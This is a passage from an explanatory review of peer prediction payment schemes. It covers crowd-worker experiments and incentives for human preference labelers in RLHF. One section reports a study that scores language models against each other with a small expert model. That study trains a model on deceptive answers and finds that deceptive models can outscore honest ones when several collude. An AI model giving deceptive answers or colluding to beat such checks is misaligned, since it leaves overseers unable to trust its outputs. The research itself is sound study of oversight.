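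Rank feedback had the highest score in the last column of the table, and its lead was largest on hard questions, where it scored 0.778 against 0.684 for the plain scoring rule. But the difference was not significant, and there were only seven hard questions, which the researchers chose because workers had done badly on them.

Mandal and colleagues reply that a week was too short to show a difference between rank feedback and the plain scoring rule. They add that a test lasting months would be difficult on Mechanical Turk, where workers talk to one another and could compare schemes. A week may well have been too short, since most questions gave little time for forecasts to become outdated. The long-term benefit is therefore an untested prediction, which the review calls a "dubious conjecture".

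### Small groups that learned to collude

The forecasting experiment could measure accuracy but not honesty, because nobody knew what the workers believed. Gao, Mao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Trick or Treat* (2014) by giving people their signals. Players on Mechanical Turk each received one of two kinds of candy and then claimed to have one kind or the other. Their pay depended on their own claim and the claims of others in their group. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims.

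The rules came from older, single-task peer prediction, which can pay people more for colluding than for being honest. In one version, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, but if everyone in a group always claimed the same candy, each player could make $1.50. The share of groups doing this rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent during the game, and only about 5 percent ended with everyone honest. When Gao and colleagues instead paid individual players a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds told the truth throughout.

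Another version of the experiment made that kind of collusion unprofitable. Honest players could expect $0.50 a round, while groups that all made the same claim got $0.15. Fewer than 2 percent of groups settled on the same claim, but none settled on honesty. Players earned an average of $0.57, more than they would have if everyone had been honest. CA's proof rules this out for the strategies it covers, so the result does not count directly against CA. It does suggest that removing the most obvious way to collude is not enough to make players honest.

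Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their game favoured flat pay, since telling the truth took no effort. Students have to read an essay before grading it, which gives them a reason to cheat that the players in the candy game lacked. Playing repeatedly with the same few people also made it easier to learn to collude, and the researchers suggest shuffling the groups between rounds. Collusion would have been harder in the forecasting experiment, where each score was an average over 100 peers.

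## What carries over to human labels for AI systems

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare responses, and most of these comparisons have no answer key. The respondents, usually called annotators in this work, see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each response a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

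1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent.

Mandal's three studies of peer prediction do not discuss language models. Two later papers, *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), mention RLHF as an application.

Peer prediction suits human labeling for AI systems because an annotator's work is hard to check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that careful people can prefer different responses, so an unusual choice may not be a mistake. Developers also pool everyone's labels with other data, which makes it nearly impossible to trace a chatbot's faults to one annotator. According to earlier work cited in the paper, more than 20 percent of the labels in many preference datasets are noise.

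### What honest labels would earn

In a hypothetical example, two annotators compare responses shown in random order and agree on 70 percent of the comparisons they share. Each picks the first response half the time, so their choices match on 50 percent of pairs of different comparisons. For honest work, CA pays them 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points per bonus task, while always picking the first response earns 0. If a careful label takes effort worth 10 cents and every comparison serves as a bonus task, a point must be worth at least 50 cents to cover that effort.

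Suppose that both annotators ask the same chatbot and copy its choice. If they agree on 95 percent of comparisons, each earns 0.45 points, or 22.5 cents, for almost no work. Honest annotators earn 10 cents, which only covers their effort.

An annotator can gain by copying a chatbot even when everyone else is honest. Suppose each comparison has a majority answer, which each honest annotator independently gives about 82 percent of the time. This produces the 70 percent agreement in the example. If the chatbot always picks the majority answer, an annotator who copies it matches an honest annotator about 82 percent of the time and earns about 0.32 points.

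### When a cheap signal pays better

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that detail-free peer prediction cannot rule out annotators reporting an easier signal than the one the designer wants. A detail-free mechanism uses only the reports, with no information about how signals are distributed, so it cannot detect which signal people are reporting. Suppose annotators can observe a second signal without effort, and it has exactly the same statistical pattern as the one the designer wants. They earn the same payments if they all report the second signal, so they are all better off doing that and skipping the work.

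CA's proof does not cover annotators who use a chatbot, just as it does not cover grading essays by length. The proof assumes one signal per task, and an annotator with a chatbot has two, their own judgment and the chatbot's answer.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted evaluator label a random share of the tasks. On these tasks, annotators earn points for matching the evaluator more often than chance would predict. On the rest, the designer can use peer prediction or pay everyone a flat amount. They prove that flat pay needs no more evaluator checks than any detail-free peer prediction mechanism they knew of, including CA.

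In the invented example, suppose honest annotators match the evaluator on 70 percent of comparisons, copiers match both the evaluator and honest annotators on 60 percent, and a point is worth $5. With flat pay on unchecked comparisons, honest annotators earn 0.1 points, or 50 cents, more than copiers on each checked comparison. Honesty takes extra effort worth 10 cents on every comparison, so checking 20 percent of them is enough to offset it. With peer prediction on unchecked comparisons, annotators earn 0.45 points on each one if everyone copies, but 0.2 if everyone is honest. The designer must then check 77 percent before universal honesty pays as well as universal copying. Smaller peer prediction payments lower this figure, but never below 20 percent.

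For this result, Gao and colleagues count only the checks and assume that the designer does not care how much annotators earn, which suits grades and badges better than wages. Checks also fail if the chatbot matches the evaluator as often as a careful annotator does. That may be harmless if the developer only wants the majority answer, but it defeats the purpose if the developer wants to know where people disagree with the chatbot.

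A designer who knows which chatbot people copy could also correct for it by collecting the chatbot's choices and taking penalty tasks only from comparisons on which it made the same choice as on the bonus task. Copiers would then match as often on penalty tasks as on bonus tasks, and average 0. Honest annotators in the example would still earn about 0.18 points, because the chatbot's choices explain little of their agreement. But if the chatbot always gave the majority answer, honest annotators would also average 0. The correction also doesn't help with other shortcuts, such as always picking the longer response.

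### Test questions and repeated questions

An alternative is to mix in test questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers should be certain and the questions should look like all the others. They select the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. In the top tenth of comparisons by confidence, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

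They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Some test questions looked like ordinary comparisons, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered every test question correctly were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than those who missed at least one. The gap was wider for the ordinary-looking questions, so they were better at identifying careful annotators. But the difference between those who passed and those who failed cannot show that the questions made anyone more careful.

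Adding questions makes such a test more reliable, but annotators who get a bonus for passing can respond by doing just enough work to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. If annotators' effort were fixed, the variance would fall exponentially. An annotator who copies a chatbot would also probably pass, since the questions are easy for a reward model.

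Using expert checks to judge individual annotators takes a lot of labour. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful only 80 or 90 percent of the time. On three of four datasets, the expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even with the best possible test, because many of the comparisons are close calls. Spot checks that only set pay can be much rarer, since they need to make honesty worthwhile on average, not judge each annotator.

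Their alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice. If an annotator is careful with probability η, and a careful annotator's two choices differ with probability δ/2, the choices agree with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with their earlier choice 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of comparisons agrees 86 percent of the time. This test allows for differences in taste, but it assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who copies a chatbot or always picks the longer response would look very consistent.

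### Comparisons that overlap

CA requires tasks that look alike in advance. When each prompt has two responses, showing them in random order helps. But developers may also collect several responses to a prompt and have annotators compare different pairs. These comparisons are linked, because people who prefer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

Chen and colleagues turn this link into a payment rule. Suppose that an annotator compares A with B. The mechanism finds one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. If the annotator prefers A, that suggests that B is weak and A is strong, so the first peer is likely to have chosen C and the second is likely to have rejected it. The rule codes each report as +1 if the annotator prefers the first-named response and −1 otherwise, and pays

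(own report × first peer's report) − (own report × second peer's report).

If everyone shares one ranking of the three responses and all six rankings are equally likely, an honest report matches the first peer's with probability 2/3 and the second peer's with probability 1/3. A report that matches only the first peer's earns 2 points, so each point is worth half as much as in the earlier example. An honest report therefore earns 2/3 of a point on average. Real annotators agree less and would earn less. Each annotator needs to make only one comparison, and ensuring that suitable peers exist multiplies the number of comparisons by at most six.

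Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that it pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Honesty also paid better than misreporting in tests on data about sushi preferences and from the music service Last.fm, although neither dataset fits the assumptions perfectly. But the proof assumes that annotators are interchangeable and share one underlying pattern of preferences, so it does not cover groups that rank responses in opposite ways. CAHU's clusters are meant to handle such groups.

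### Borderline opinions

Annotators also label single responses, for example as harmful or safe. Their opinions are more fine-grained than these two labels, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this can undermine the incentives for honest reports. In the paper's main example, an annotator's opinion is a number, the sum of a shared component and a personal one, both drawn from a standard bell curve. The designer announces a cutoff, and annotators are supposed to report "high" if their opinion is above it.

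Suppose the designer pays for plain agreement and sets the cutoff at 0.1. An annotator whose opinion is 0.11 should report "high", but expects a peer to do so with probability only 0.48, and so reports "low". As others near the cutoff do the same, the effective cutoff rises and gives the next borderline group a reason to switch, until everyone reports "low".

Subtracting chance agreement stops this collapse, but the designer still cannot choose the cutoff. Suppose the designer wants "high" to mean an opinion above 1, and about 24 percent of opinions are above 1. An annotator whose opinion is exactly 1 expects a peer to report "high" about 34 percent of the time. Reporting "high" therefore earns 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 on average, and reporting "low" earns −0.10. Annotators just below the cutoff also gain by reporting "high", so the cutoff falls until it reaches 0, where half of all reports are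 "high". For comparisons in random order, the designer wants an even split. But if only a few responses are harmful, annotators would learn to flag far too many.

Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for more detailed answers (such as low, medium or high), scoring them with CA, and then converting them to two categories. In their bell-curve example, this gives the designer more cutoffs to choose from, though not all of them.

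### When pay is not proportional to points

Under CA, honest reporting earns the highest score on average, which is enough for annotators who value every extra point equally. An annotator who gets a bonus above some score, or loses the job below one, also cares about the chance of reaching that score, so a guarantee about the average may not be enough.

Suppose two annotators from the 70 percent example label the same two comparisons, and CA uses each comparison once as the bonus task and once as the penalty task. If both are honest, each gets the best possible score 24.5 percent of the time, the worst 4.5 percent of the time, and zero otherwise. An annotator who always picks the first response always scores zero, so someone who would lose the job after a negative score may prefer to do that.

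Zhang and colleagues want honest raters to have the best chance of reaching any given score when their peers are honest. They find that no existing mechanism achieves this without strong assumptions. One fix is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example, an honest rater would win 60 percent of the time, and a rater who always picks the first response would win 50 percent of the time. A single lottery is very noisy, so they suggest splitting the tasks into groups and holding one lottery for each group.

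They also propose enforced agreement, a mechanism that suits two-way comparisons. The designer decides in advance how often each answer should appear, such as 50 times each in 100 comparisons. If an annotator gives one answer too often, the mechanism flips randomly chosen reports until the counts match, then pays for agreement with a peer. Someone who always picks the first response has 50 reports flipped and matches an honest peer about half the time. With two possible answers, the mechanism has the property they want whenever annotators' signals are positively correlated. It does not stop annotators from copying the same chatbot, because the chatbot's choices already split evenly when the order of responses is random.

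### Scoring language models against each other

Peer prediction can also score the models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question, and use another model, called the expert, to compare the answers. The expert estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A's score is

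log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict the other answers. Because the expert supplies the probabilities, the method does not need a Delta matrix and works on long written answers.

The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. To test the method as a training signal, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well.

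The method also identified deceptive answers from models more than 100 times the expert's size. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it is shown, so misleading answers harm its predictions more and lose more points.

Collusion remains a problem. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the models were deceptive. Results were better with a smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

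The scores also track accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore works best where answer keys are easiest to find. This weakens the case for using it on subjective questions, where CAH also tends to reward honest respondents less.

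### Annotators who want to steer the model

Peer prediction is designed for annotators who are motivated by pay, but some may care more about what the chatbot says. For example, an annotator might give up 10 cents a label to promote a political view.

Mandal's later work addresses this second motive. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), Mandal and his co-authors study annotators who misreport to influence the trained model. The team avoids payments, which it calls "often impractical in real-world applications", and aims for a strategyproof training method, under which no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting.

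In their setting, each annotator values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ between annotators. Each annotator labels a fixed set of comparisons, and may label them as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives annotators the highest average value.

Existing methods are easy to manipulate. One of the paper's examples has two features, here called brevity and warmth. The first annotator values only brevity and the second only warmth. The developer can choose a style with 0.5 of each, or one with 0.75 brevity and no warmth. The balanced style gives a total value of 1 and the brief style 0.75, so honest labels lead to the balanced style. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the balanced style's apparent total falls to 0.5. The developer then picks the brief style, and the first annotator's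 value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that completely prevents this, called a strategyproof method, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average value when there are k annotators. Collecting more labels does not remove this limit. In the proof, they treat training as an election. A classic voting theorem shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and those two options may be worthless to everyone.

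They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. For each annotator, find the weights that best explain their labels, and the range of weights that remain plausible.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Because the individual weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
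3. Choose the model whose value is highest under the least favourable medians in the set.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five annotators weight a feature at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 3.2 and the median is 2. If the last annotator reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 21.2 but the median stays at 2.

With d features and n labels per annotator, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. It also depends on how well the comparisons cover all the models that the developer might choose. Halving this bound takes four times as many labels. If annotators are honest, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most an amount on the order of

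√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model. More annotators shrink the first term but increase the second. If their number doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

These guarantees hold only if the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making responses briefer without making them colder. The two styles in the example do not allow this. The method also does not reward effort, so an annotator who does not care about the model has no reason to read the responses.

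CAHU could pay annotators for honest labels, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group when annotators disagree. If six of ten annotators give warmth a weight of 0 and the other four give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4. A developer who uses the median ignores the minority on warmth. One who maximises the value to the worst-off annotator, as some other RLHF methods do, may give the minority much more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the population whose preferences matter and that the average is the right goal.
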